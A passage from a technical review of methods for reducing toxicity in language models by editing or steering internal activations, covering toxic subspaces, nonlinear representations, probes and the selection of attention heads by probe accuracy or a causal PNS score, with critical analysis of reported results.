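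Sparse autoencoder features are also not clearly better detectors than ordinary probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which they did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

### The global toxic subspace

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, proposed that toxicity occupies one subspace shared by all layers. Part of their motivation was that removing individual neurons does little. In the revised and extended version, *Projecting Out the Malice* (January 2026), switching off the 500 feed-forward neurons with the most toxic value vectors reduced toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Other neurons can still promote toxic words, because a value vector that points away from toxicity promotes swear words when its activation is negative.

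Their method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** They run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and record the output of each feed-forward layer. For each layer they subtract the non-toxic outputs from the toxic ones, which gives a matrix with one row per pair. They centre this matrix to reduce the influence of common words. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of the variation between rows, and the top few become candidates.
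2. **Rank.** For each candidate direction $c$ they compute $e_w \cdot c$ for every token $w$, as in the nearest-word test for GPT-2's probe. The candidate's score is the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. **Pool.** They keep the candidates, from any layer, whose scores are well above average. A principal component analysis reduces these to $r$ perpendicular unit vectors $g_1, \dots, g_r$, enough to cover 75% to 80% of the variance.
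4. **Project out.** In a chosen range of layers, they edit every value vector $v_n$ permanently:

$$v_n \leftarrow v_n - \sum_{i=1}^{r} g_i\,(g_i \cdot v_n)$$

After this edit, no neuron in those layers can write anything along the subspace. Attention heads still can, because the edit doesn't touch them.

The evidence that layers share the subspace is mixed. In the 2025 version, the five highest-ranked directions in GPT-2 Medium came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and their cosine similarities were close to 1. On its own, that suggests several layers share a single direction. The revision gives better evidence for a subspace, because some layers had nearly identical directions (such as layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B) but other toxic directions were less similar. In the earliest and last layers, the extracted directions mostly did not correspond to toxic words.

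Duan and colleagues also tested whether a middle-layer direction $d$ works at other layers. They averaged each layer's activations over 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences to get $\bar{x}_\ell$, added $100\,d$, and looked at which tokens scored highest. In the first and last layers of both models, the top tokens changed from harmless ones to swear words. But the score of each token is just

$$e_w \cdot (\bar{x}_\ell + 100\,d) = e_w \cdot \bar{x}_\ell + 100\,(e_w \cdot d)$$

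The swear words already had the largest values of $e_w \cdot d$, so a large enough multiplier puts them at the top whatever $\bar{x}_\ell$ is. The model never processes the shifted activation, so this test can't show that other layers use the direction.

The detoxification results are more informative. Duan and colleagues used Detoxify to score the first ten tokens of each continuation of the 1,199 prompts. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one.

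| Model | Dimensions removed | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | After removing a random subspace | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 11.85, 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 10.60, 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 9.67, 10.14 |
| GPT-J-6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 13.24, 14.27 |
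| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 9.71, 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 15.76, 17.37 |

Removing at most 14 dimensions cut toxicity by 38% to 54%, while removing random ones barely changed toxicity and raised perplexity more. This is good evidence that these particular directions matter. The method also reduced toxicity more than ProFS, an earlier method that builds a separate subspace for each layer, on all six models, although the difference on Gemma was tiny (0.228 against 0.231). On Qwen3-14B, keeping more principal components lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity somewhat, so the extra dimensions have some effect on toxicity.

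It is less clear that the subspace represents toxicity in general. The ranking step selects directions by counting bad words, so it would discard a direction for polite contempt, which would score close to zero. As expected, the two main remaining directions in each model mostly promote swear words and sexual vocabulary, much like the main directions of GPT-2's 128 toxic value vectors. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier's scores could replace the word list, which would be worth trying on implicit hate.

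In one example of this problem, they gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that begins "Get your head out of your" and then asks for politeness. The unedited model supplied the usual vulgar word and scored 0.855. The edited model wrote "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 0.011, although the insult is the same.

### A subspace from gradients

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, argue that differences between activations show what correlates with toxicity but may not cause it. They use gradients instead. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation for toxicity. They delete one token at a time and label it toxic if its removal lowers the score by more than a threshold. For each toxic token $y$, they compute how the final-layer activation $h$ would have to change to make that token more likely. They normalise these gradients and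 use a singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions that best summarise them.

Leaving out the final normalisation step, we can write the gradient explicitly:

$$\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h) = e_y - \sum_w p(w \mid h)\, e_w$$

This is the output vector of the toxic token minus the average output vector of the tokens the model predicted, so the subspace mostly summarises the output vectors of toxic words. The classifier scores the whole continuation, which improves on a fixed list, but the resulting directions still represent individual words.

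During generation, Singh and colleagues replace $h$ with $h - \beta P h$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace and $\beta$ sets the strength. Unlike subtracting a fixed vector, this leaves $h$ unchanged if $h$ has no component in the subspace. With $\beta = 0.5$, toxicity in Mistral-7B fell from 50.39% to 31.39% and perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19. Toxicity in GPT-J-6B fell from 50.89% to 36.21%.

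Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium hardly changed, from 54.25% to 53.93%. The paper attributes this to the model's small size, but that is doubtful because an earlier method in the same comparison, which removes a subspace layer by layer, cut the model's toxicity to 24.49%. In the DPO study, subtracting one probe vector at the last layer also nearly halved the same model's Perspective score. The failure probably has more to do with the paper's subspace or the way the researchers removed it.

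In Mistral-7B, combining the two methods lowered toxicity to 29.68%, compared with 34.78% for the layer-by-layer method alone. So neither subspace contains everything that leads to toxic words in that model.

### Circles and shells

A subspace is still a linear object, and researchers have found representations that are not linear even within a subspace. Lee and colleagues list several in their survey. GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and some models represent numbers along a spiral. GRUs, an older type of recurrent network, represent a token's position on concentric shells, using distance from the centre rather than direction.

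Suppose day $k$ of the week lies at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$. A linear probe can pick out any one day, since a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. But adding a fixed vector can't move every day to the next one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Steering this way would require rotating the activation instead.

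With concentric shells, even the linear probe fails. Any flat boundary that has the whole inner shell on one side also has part of the outer shell on that side. The two shells have the same mean, so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe can separate them if the squared distance from the centre is added as a feature.

No published experiment appears to show a circle, spiral or set of shells for toxicity.

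### When toxicity depends on a combination

A more plausible worry is that toxicity is a product of two features. For sentences about a group of people, let $w = +1$ if the sentence contains an abusive description ("vermin") and $w = -1$ if it contains a flattering one ("decent people"). Let $s = +1$ if the speaker asserts the description and $s = -1$ if the speaker rejects it. "They are vermin" and "don't tell me they are decent people" are toxic, while "they are decent people" and "nobody should call them vermin" are harmless. The product $ws$ is $+1$ for the toxic sentences and $-1$ for the harmless ones.

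Suppose that a layer represents $w$ and $s$ along two perpendicular directions, as in the invented model that answers insults with insults, so that each sentence is a point $(w, s)$. If the four cases are equally common, both classes average to the origin, so the difference of means is zero, and the best linear probe gets only three cases right. A linear probe has the form $f = \alpha w + \beta s + b$ and answers "toxic" when $f > 0$. The sum of $f$ over the two toxic cases is $2b$, and so is the sum over the two harmless cases. Getting all four right would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The probe $w + s - 1$ classifies asserted abuse and both harmless cases correctly, but it misses rejected praise.

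If we add the product as a third coordinate, the points become $(w, s, ws)$. The difference of means is now $(0,0,2)$, and a probe that uses only the third coordinate classifies every point correctly. Two feed-forward neurons with the same value vector are enough to compute this coordinate, one active when $w$ and $s$ are both positive and the other when both are negative, so toxicity lies along a single direction after that layer.

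Steering before the product is computed has a very different effect from steering afterward. In this table, a positive number means that the later layers treat the sentence as toxic.

| Sentence | Original $ws$ | Set $w$ to 0 | Subtract 2 from $w$ | Subtract 2 from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted abuse $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rejected praise $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Rejected abuse $(1, -1)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
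| Asserted praise $(-1, 1)$ | −1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Subtracting 2 from $w$, which steers away from abusive words, fixes the obvious insult but makes the implicit insult worse and turns the defence of the group into an attack. Removing $w$ leaves the model unable to tell the four cases apart. Only steering along the product works for all four cases, and this is possible only after some layer has computed the product.

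Real datasets don't contain the four cases in equal numbers, which can hide the problem. Suppose half the texts are toxic, 90% of the toxic texts are asserted abuse, and 90% of the harmless ones are asserted praise. The difference of means is then $(1.6, 0)$, which points along the abusive-word direction. The best linear probe is right 95% of the time, even though toxicity is still a product. On a test set with equal numbers of each case, its accuracy would fall to 75%.

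A probe accuracy of 94% on Jigsaw comments therefore doesn't rule out a product code for toxicity. A balanced test set would reveal such a code at the layer being probed, but no published test has established that one exists.

### Nonlinear steering

If toxicity had a strongly nonlinear code at the layers where people steer, nonlinear methods should clearly outperform linear ones there. The most direct comparison comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They trained an autoencoder on the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity labels. Its encoder $e$ compresses an activation $h$ into a code that should contain no information about toxicity. Its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from that code and a label $c$. To steer, they change the label from toxic to non-toxic and add the difference:

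$$h' = h + \beta\left[D(e(h), c_{\text{non-toxic}}) - D(e(h), c_{\text{toxic}})\right]$$

The size and direction of this shift depend on $h$, whereas activation addition, the standard linear method, adds the same vector for every $h$. MiMiC, another baseline, applies an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that matches the means and covariances of the two groups. The researchers tuned each method's strength so that all methods kept continuations equally close to the prompt's topic.

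| Topical similarity | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.387 | No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| About 0.35 | Activation addition | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| | MiMiC | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| About 0.30 | Activation addition | 0.047 | 4.98 |
| | MiMiC | 0.034 | 5.28 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.037 | 4.77 |
| About 0.26 | Activation addition | 0.029 | 6.60 |
| | MiMiC | 0.018 | 7.66 |
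| | Nonlinear | 0.018 | 6.86 |

The nonlinear method is slightly better overall, mostly because its perplexity is lower than MiMiC's, but the linear methods reduce toxicity nearly as much. This suggests that the last layer has little nonlinear structure that steering could use. The result is weaker evidence about earlier layers, because the network has had fewer steps by then to turn a product of features into a single direction.

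Other methods achieve larger gains by varying the shift. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) divides activations into clusters and steers them cluster by cluster. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it outperformed Linear-AcT, which uses one affine map, with relative toxicity reductions of up to 43% when scored by a classifier and 42% when scored by a language model. This is consistent with toxic text coming in several kinds that need different corrections, but it doesn't show that any one kind has a curved or product code.

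A simpler nonlinear method is to keep one vector but apply it only when the text seems toxic. *GAPS* (2026) reports that two existing methods of this sort had lower perplexity than unconditional steering at the same level of toxicity. Singh and colleagues found that applying their projection only when a classifier predicted toxicity, rather than every time, gave Mistral-7B lower toxicity (28.60% instead of 31.39%) and lower perplexity (8.58 instead of 9.19). In the two-feature example, a gate like this could correct asserted abuse without changing the sentence that defends the group. But gating would help even if toxicity were perfectly linear, because it leaves harmless text alone.

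*Curveball Steering* (2026) goes further by steering along curved sets. It uses a polynomial kernel, a function that compares two activations as if they included all products of two or three coordinates. It moves the activation in the larger space that includes these products, then finds an ordinary activation that approximately matches the result. In the two-feature example, the larger space would have $ws$ as a coordinate, so moving in a straight line there could change toxicity without changing the words alone.

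### Can a nonlinear probe be trusted?

Nonlinear probes would be a more direct test, because they can find a nonlinear code without damaging the model's output. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds probes from products of activations, which could represent $ws$ exactly. However, its labels mark whole prompts as harmful or harmless, which is different from marking toxicity, since a polite request for help with a crime is harmful but not toxic.

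The main objection to flexible probes is that they can learn the task themselves. Given only $w$ and $s$, a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product even if the language model never does. Its success would then show only that $w$ and $s$ are present in the model, not that the model multiplies them. Hewitt and Liang's random-label test supports this objection, since their probe with a hidden layer learned most of the random labels. Using only linear probes doesn't fully solve the problem, though, and *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) notes that even the claim that linear probes memorise less is disputed.

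One way to test whether a probe is working out the answer by itself is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the state of the board much better than a linear probe did. On the randomised network, the hidden layer made almost no difference, and the error stayed at around 26%. So the probe could not work out the board by itself, and training must have put the information into the activations in a usable form.

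Even so, the model turned out to have a simple linear code for a feature that the researchers had not thought to label. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Colour is the product of that feature and whose turn it is, just as toxicity is the product of $w$ and $s$ in the example. So if linear probes fail on some kind of toxicity, it is worth trying other labels, such as whether the speaker endorses the abuse, before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

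There is also a mathematical reason why a nonlinear probe can do better even when every feature is a direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe vector $b_i$ with $b_i \cdot x \approx z_i$. Substituting the sum gives

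$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The last term is interference from other features. When a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, this interference can overwhelm the signal that a linear probe reads. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, while linear decoding of every feature needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. With 100 active features, linear decoding needs about 20 times as many dimensions, ignoring constants.

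The formula also shows why the best vector for detecting toxicity may be the wrong one for steering. The detection vector $b_i$ must overlap little with the directions of the other features, so it may point well away from $a_i$. But changing how toxic the activation is without changing anything else requires moving it along $a_i$.

A more direct test for toxicity would start with linear erasure, which removes everything that a linear probe could use. Simai and colleagues point out that nonlinear probes can still recover an attribute after such erasure, and their erasure experiments cover gender and race. The experiment would erase linear information about toxicity at a middle layer and train a nonlinear probe on what remains. The same probe trained on a randomised network would serve as a control. If the probe could recover toxicity only from the trained network, researchers would next have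 to show that restoring the linear part alone does not restore the toxic output.

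## Choosing heads by probe accuracy or by a causal score

Anyone who wants to steer only a few attention heads has to decide which ones. The usual method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a paper on truthfulness that ranked heads by how accurately a linear probe could tell true answers from false ones. *CausalDetox* (Wang and colleagues) kept the steering step but ranked heads with a score from causal inference.

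### Inference-time intervention

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. Li and colleagues fed it questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They recorded each head's output at the last token and trained one probe per head to separate true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

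They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and steered them with the formula later used in *CausalDetox*. Each head's steering vector was its average output on true answers minus its average on false ones. Their main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining to comment. Steering raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%.

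Random directions gave only 31.2%, so the direction matters. The probe's weight vector gave 34.8%, much less than the difference of means did. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. If so, it is odd to choose heads by how well their probes correlate with truth.

The evidence for the choice of heads is weaker. Steering all the heads gave 35.4% at best, and steering the selected 48 gave 42.3%. However, the best strength for all heads was a quarter of the best strength for the selected ones, probably because the effects of steering many heads add up and start to damage the text. The comparison shows that it helps to steer fewer heads, but the researchers would have had to steer 48 random heads to show that these 48 were special. A single probe trained on the outputs of all heads together reached 84.4%, barely more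 than the best single head, so the heads seem to encode much of the same information about truth.

The vectors that the researchers add don't depend on the text, so steering a set of heads $\mathcal{H}$ in layer $\ell$ just adds one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\Delta x^{(\ell)} = \alpha \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sigma^{(\ell,h)}\, W_O^{(\ell,h)} v^{(\ell,h)}$$

Li and colleagues point out that developers can store this steering vector in the model's weights as a bias. Adding that bias gives the same output without intervening on any head, so successful steering can't show that the selected heads caused the original behaviour.

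### Steering every head

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, applied head steering to toxicity without selecting heads. They had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts, kept the 500 with the highest Perspective scores, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely. The average difference over 20 of these pairs gave a vector $v$ for each head. During generation, every head's output changes by

$$z \leftarrow z + (1 + p)\,\alpha\, v$$

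where $p$ is the accuracy of that head's probe. Since accuracy ranges from about 0.5 to 1, the head with the best probe gets at most a third more weight than the head with the worst.

On 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average of each prompt's highest toxicity score fell from 0.557 to 0.203, and perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8. The researchers then tested different weights on 100 prompts.

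| Heads steered | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted by probe accuracy | 0.203 | 39.4 |
| All, with equal weights | 0.207 | 39.4 |
| The half with the most accurate probes | 0.262 | 33.2 |
| The half with the least accurate probes | 0.315 | 31.0 |

Li, Wei and colleagues read these results as support for weighting heads by probe accuracy, but equal weights did about as well. Even steering only the worse half of the heads gave a toxicity of 0.315, roughly 40% below the unsteered model's 0.557 on the full test set. Steering the better half reduced toxicity more but also raised perplexity more, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering.

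The choice of sentence pairs mattered about as much as the choice of heads. Steering all heads gave 0.327 when the pairs came from ParaDetox instead of the model's own texts. So, at least for GPT-2 Large, steering against toxicity doesn't depend on finding a few special heads.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues object that a probe can be accurate for a head that does not influence the output. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Wang and Jordan (2021) had earlier adapted PNS in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* to judge the features a neural network learns.

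Let $Z$ be a feature that is on (1) or off (0), and let $Y = 1$ if a text is toxic. Write $Y(1)$ for the label the text would have if we switched the feature on, and $Y(0)$ for its label if we switched it off. Three probabilities follow:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(0) = 0 \mid Z = 1, Y = 1\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(1) = 1 \mid Z = 0, Y = 0\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(0) = 0,\ Y(1) = 1\big)$$

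The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a toxic text with the feature would be harmless without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a harmless text without the feature would become toxic if we added it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all texts that would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it.

Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so PNS has to be bounded. Let $p_{\text{on}}$ be the share of texts that are toxic only with the feature on, $p_{\text{off}}$ the share that are toxic only with it off, and $p_{\text{both}}$ the share that are toxic either way. Writing $\mathrm{do}(Z = 1)$ for switching the feature on by intervention, we get

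$$P(Y{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(Z{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(Z{=}0)) = (p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{on}}) - (p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{off}}) = p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}$$

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a text is toxic with the feature on and harmless with it off. It is at least the share of texts that are toxic with the feature on minus the share that are toxic with it off. If these shares are 60% and 25%, PNS is at least 35%. The bound is exact if switching the feature on never makes a toxic text harmless.

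This condition fails in the earlier two-feature example, where a text is toxic when the product of $w$ (abusive or flattering words) and $s$ (asserted or rejected) is $+1$. Switching $w$ from flattery to abuse makes a text toxic when $s = 1$ and harmless when $s = -1$. If the two cases are equally common, $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are both 0.5. PNS is then 0.5, but the lower bound is 0, even with perfect data from real interventions.

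### From interventions to a regression

Wang and colleagues estimate the causal score from recorded activations and labels, without intervening on the heads. This is possible only under Wang and Jordan's assumptions about how the data arose.

Wang and Jordan's main example is a set of images labelled by people. The pixels determine the label, because annotators look at nothing else. The pixels are also correlated with each other because of an unobserved common cause $C$, such as the design of the image. If $C$ can be worked out from the pixels, and every value of the feature can occur with every value of $C$, then

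$$P(Y = y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z)) = \int P(Y = y \mid Z = z, C = c)\, P(c)\, dc$$

In other words, we can compare examples that share the same $C$ and then average over its values.

*CausalDetox* replaces pixels with head outputs, but the analogy fails because annotators label the text without seeing the activations. The text determines both its label and the head's output, so changing the output wouldn't change the label. The estimate can therefore show that a head's output predicts whether the input is toxic, but it provides little evidence about whether the head makes the model's continuation toxic. Wang and colleagues don't claim full causal identification of the language model. They use PNS to select heads and rely on a separate ablation experiment for causal support.

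To estimate $C$, they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and use the 32 numbers in its compressed code. They concede that the selected heads may differ from the true causes if these numbers miss an important confounder. They then fit a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance $\eta^2$ for each head:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z + \gamma \cdot c + \text{noise}$$

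For text $i$, let $a_i = \beta \cdot (z_i - \bar{z})$ be the head's contribution to the prediction and $g_i = \gamma \cdot (c_i - \bar{c})$ the contribution of the confounder, both relative to their averages. The head's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2\eta^2} \sum_i \left(a_i^2 + 2 a_i g_i\right)$$

They calculate $S$ for every head and keep the $K$ heads with the highest values. This takes six seconds, compared with 27 seconds to train a probe on every head. Both times are negligible next to the roughly one GPU hour needed to extract the activations.

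### The score of a toy head

Suppose that a head outputs a single number $z$, that $c$ is also a single number, and that we have twelve texts:

| $z$ | $c$ | Toxic texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The best fit is $Y = 0.5 + 0.25z + 0.25c$. It predicts the labels in the first and last rows exactly and is off by 0.5 for the other four texts, so $\eta^2 = 4 \times 0.25 / 12 = 1/12$. Each $a_i^2$ is 0.0625, and the twelve of them sum to 0.75. The product $a_i g_i$ is $0.0625$ for eight texts and $-0.0625$ for four, so the second term adds $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The score is

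$$S = 6 \times (0.75 + 0.5) = 7.5$$

The logarithm of a probability can't be positive, so 7.5 is not the logarithm of PNS, although Wang and colleagues label it that way. Wang and Jordan derived the formula as an approximation up to an unknown constant, which *CausalDetox* leaves out. We can use the score to rank heads, but not to estimate the probability that any head is necessary or sufficient.

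In the example, 40% of the score comes from the overlap between the head and the confounder. Researchers usually adjust for a confounder to remove its influence. Here the adjustment affects $\beta$, but the second term raises the score of heads that overlap with $c$.

The version of the score in *CausalDetox* can miss a head that encodes toxicity nonlinearly. If the head instead outputs the pair $(w, s)$, with three texts for each of the four combinations, and $c$ is unrelated to either, then neither feature predicts toxicity by itself and the regression sets $\beta$ to zero. The head's score is zero even though its output determines toxicity exactly. Wang and Jordan offer the linear Gaussian model only as an example, so a researcher could add a term for the product of $w$ and $s$.

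The opposite error is also possible. If we disconnect a head in the last layer from everything that follows, the model can no longer use its output, but the head's score stays the same because the formula doesn't depend on the text the model writes or on which words the head promotes. Two heads with identical outputs also get identical scores, even if neither is necessary while the other is working. The score shares these weaknesses with probe accuracy, so only experiments can justify using it.

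### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues trained and tested on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences with the same meaning. ParaDetox already has such pairs. For ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate corpus, they had the chat model Vicuna-13B write one toxic and one polite paraphrase of each sentence. They chose Vicuna because the LLaMA models they tried often refused, and they note that the paraphrases may inherit its biases. Each model then continued the test sentences, and Detoxify scored the continuations. The table compares heads selected by probe accuracy with heads selected by the PNS score, using the same steering method for both.

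| Texts | Model | Unsteered | Chosen by probe | Chosen by PNS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 |
| | Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 |
| Implicit Hate | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 0.228 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| | Qwen-7B | 0.283 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
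| ParaDetox | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| | Qwen-7B | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

The heads chosen by PNS score gave the lowest toxicity in all twelve rows. They reduced it by 10% to 49%, while perplexity rose by at most 16%. Their advantage over the probe-selected heads was smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05. In half of the rows, this advantage was less than the larger of the two reported standard deviations. Individual rows are therefore weak evidence, but the same method is unlikely to have done better in all twelve by chance.

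Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Detoxify can miss subtle toxicity, so they also rated LLaMA-3-8B's continuations of 60 prompts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The share they judged toxic fell from 24.0% to 20.3% with probe-selected heads and to 18.4% with PNS-selected heads. The drop from 24.0% to 18.4% is a difference of three or four continuations, so these ratings agree with the automatic scores but add little evidence.

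Steering vectors also transferred between datasets. With vectors computed from ToxiGen, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.216 on Implicit Hate and 0.363 on ParaDetox, almost the same as with each dataset's own vectors. Mistral-7B did slightly worse on ParaDetox with the transferred vectors (0.280 instead of 0.248). ToxiGen's original sentences contain almost no swear words and ParaDetox's contain many, so the transfer is some evidence that the vectors capture more than swearing. The evidence is weaker because Vicuna rewrote the ToxiGen sentences, and asking it for a "toxic version" may well have added swear words. All the experiments were in English.

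### Steering random heads

The most useful control is to steer the same number of randomly chosen heads, which neither of the earlier head-steering studies did. Wang and colleagues ran this control on LLaMA-3-8B with ToxiGen, using a variant they call local steering.

Ordinary, or global, steering uses the same vector for each head whatever the prompt. Local steering first finds the $k$ training pairs most similar to the prompt and averages their differences. For a given head,

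$$v_{\text{local}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \left(z_j^{-} - z_j^{+}\right), \qquad v_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1 - \lambda)\, v_{\text{local}}(x) + \lambda\, v_{\text{global}}$$

where $z_j^{-}$ and $z_j^{+}$ are the head's outputs on the harmless and toxic sentences of pair $j$. The weights $u_j$ sum to one and are larger for more similar pairs. The researchers' reason for doing this is that toxic language comes in many forms, so a single average direction may be too coarse.

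With $k = 256$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the control gave these results:

| Heads steered | Toxicity | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2499 | | 13.01 |
| 36 random heads | 0.2446 | 2.1% | 14.85 |
| 36 heads with the most accurate probes | 0.2041 | 18.3% | 14.23 |
| 36 heads with the highest PNS scores | 0.1728 | 30.9% | 14.76 |

This is good evidence that some heads are much better places to steer than others. Steering the random heads raised perplexity just as much, so it disturbed the model without making it less toxic. That counts against the explanation that their vectors are just shorter because their outputs differ less between toxic and harmless sentences. The result is also compatible with the one in GPT-2 Large, where steering the worse half of the heads still reduced toxicity, because a small effect per head can add up over hundreds of heads and still be barely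 noticeable with 36.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because 30.9% is the best of several settings. With the same 36 heads and the same strength, $k = 128$ reduced toxicity by 11.2%, and $\lambda = 0.5$ with $k = 256$ reduced it by 15.7%. Both reductions are smaller than the 18.3% for probe-selected heads, for which Wang and colleagues report only one setting.

A second control is hard to interpret. To check whether the pairing of sentences matters, they shuffled the harmless sentences among the retrieved pairs, and toxicity returned to 0.2482. According to their formula, though, shuffling should change nothing, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

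$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \left(z^{-}_{\pi(i)} - z^{+}_i\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z^{-}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z^{+}_i$$

Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as the weights or the set from which the harmless sentences came.

### Local against global steering

Wang and colleagues conclude that local steering is better than global steering. In their main comparison with 36 heads, this was true at only one neighbourhood size:

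| Steering | 18 heads | 36 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.2381 | 0.1829 |
| Local, $k = 64$ | 0.2401 | 0.2359 |
| Local, $k = 128$ | 0.2215 | 0.2218 |
| Local, $k = 256$ | 0.2191 | 0.1728 |

With 18 heads, local steering outperformed global steering at two of the three neighbourhood sizes. With both 18 and 36 heads, it worked best with the largest neighbourhood, where the local vector should be closest to the global one. Local steering also raised perplexity, from 13.02 to 14.76 in the best case with 36 heads.

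The effect of $\lambda$ is another reason for caution. With 36 heads and $k = 256$, toxicity was 0.173 at $\lambda = 0.25$, 0.211 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.183 with the global vector alone ($\lambda = 1$). There is no obvious reason why the intermediate vector should work worse than the other two. If the higher toxicity at $\lambda = 0.5$ is noise, the noise is larger than local steering's 0.01 advantage over the global vector. These results neither support nor rule out the idea that different kinds of toxicity need different directions.

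### Switching the heads off

Ablation tests the localisation claim more directly than steering. Wang and colleagues switched off the highest-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B, without steering, and measured toxicity on ToxiGen.

| Heads removed | PNS ranking: toxicity | Perplexity | Probe ranking: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 0.2499 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 12.94 | 0.2443 | 18.95 |
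| 12 | 0.2250 | 14.01 | 0.2577 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 15.40 | 0.2372 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 16.09 | 0.2392 | 30.53 |

Removing the top 36 heads by PNS score cut toxicity by 16.4%, and removing each further group of heads lowered it a little more. Removing the top 36 by probe accuracy cut toxicity by only 4.3% and more than doubled perplexity. So the heads chosen by PNS score contribute more to toxic output than those chosen by probe accuracy.

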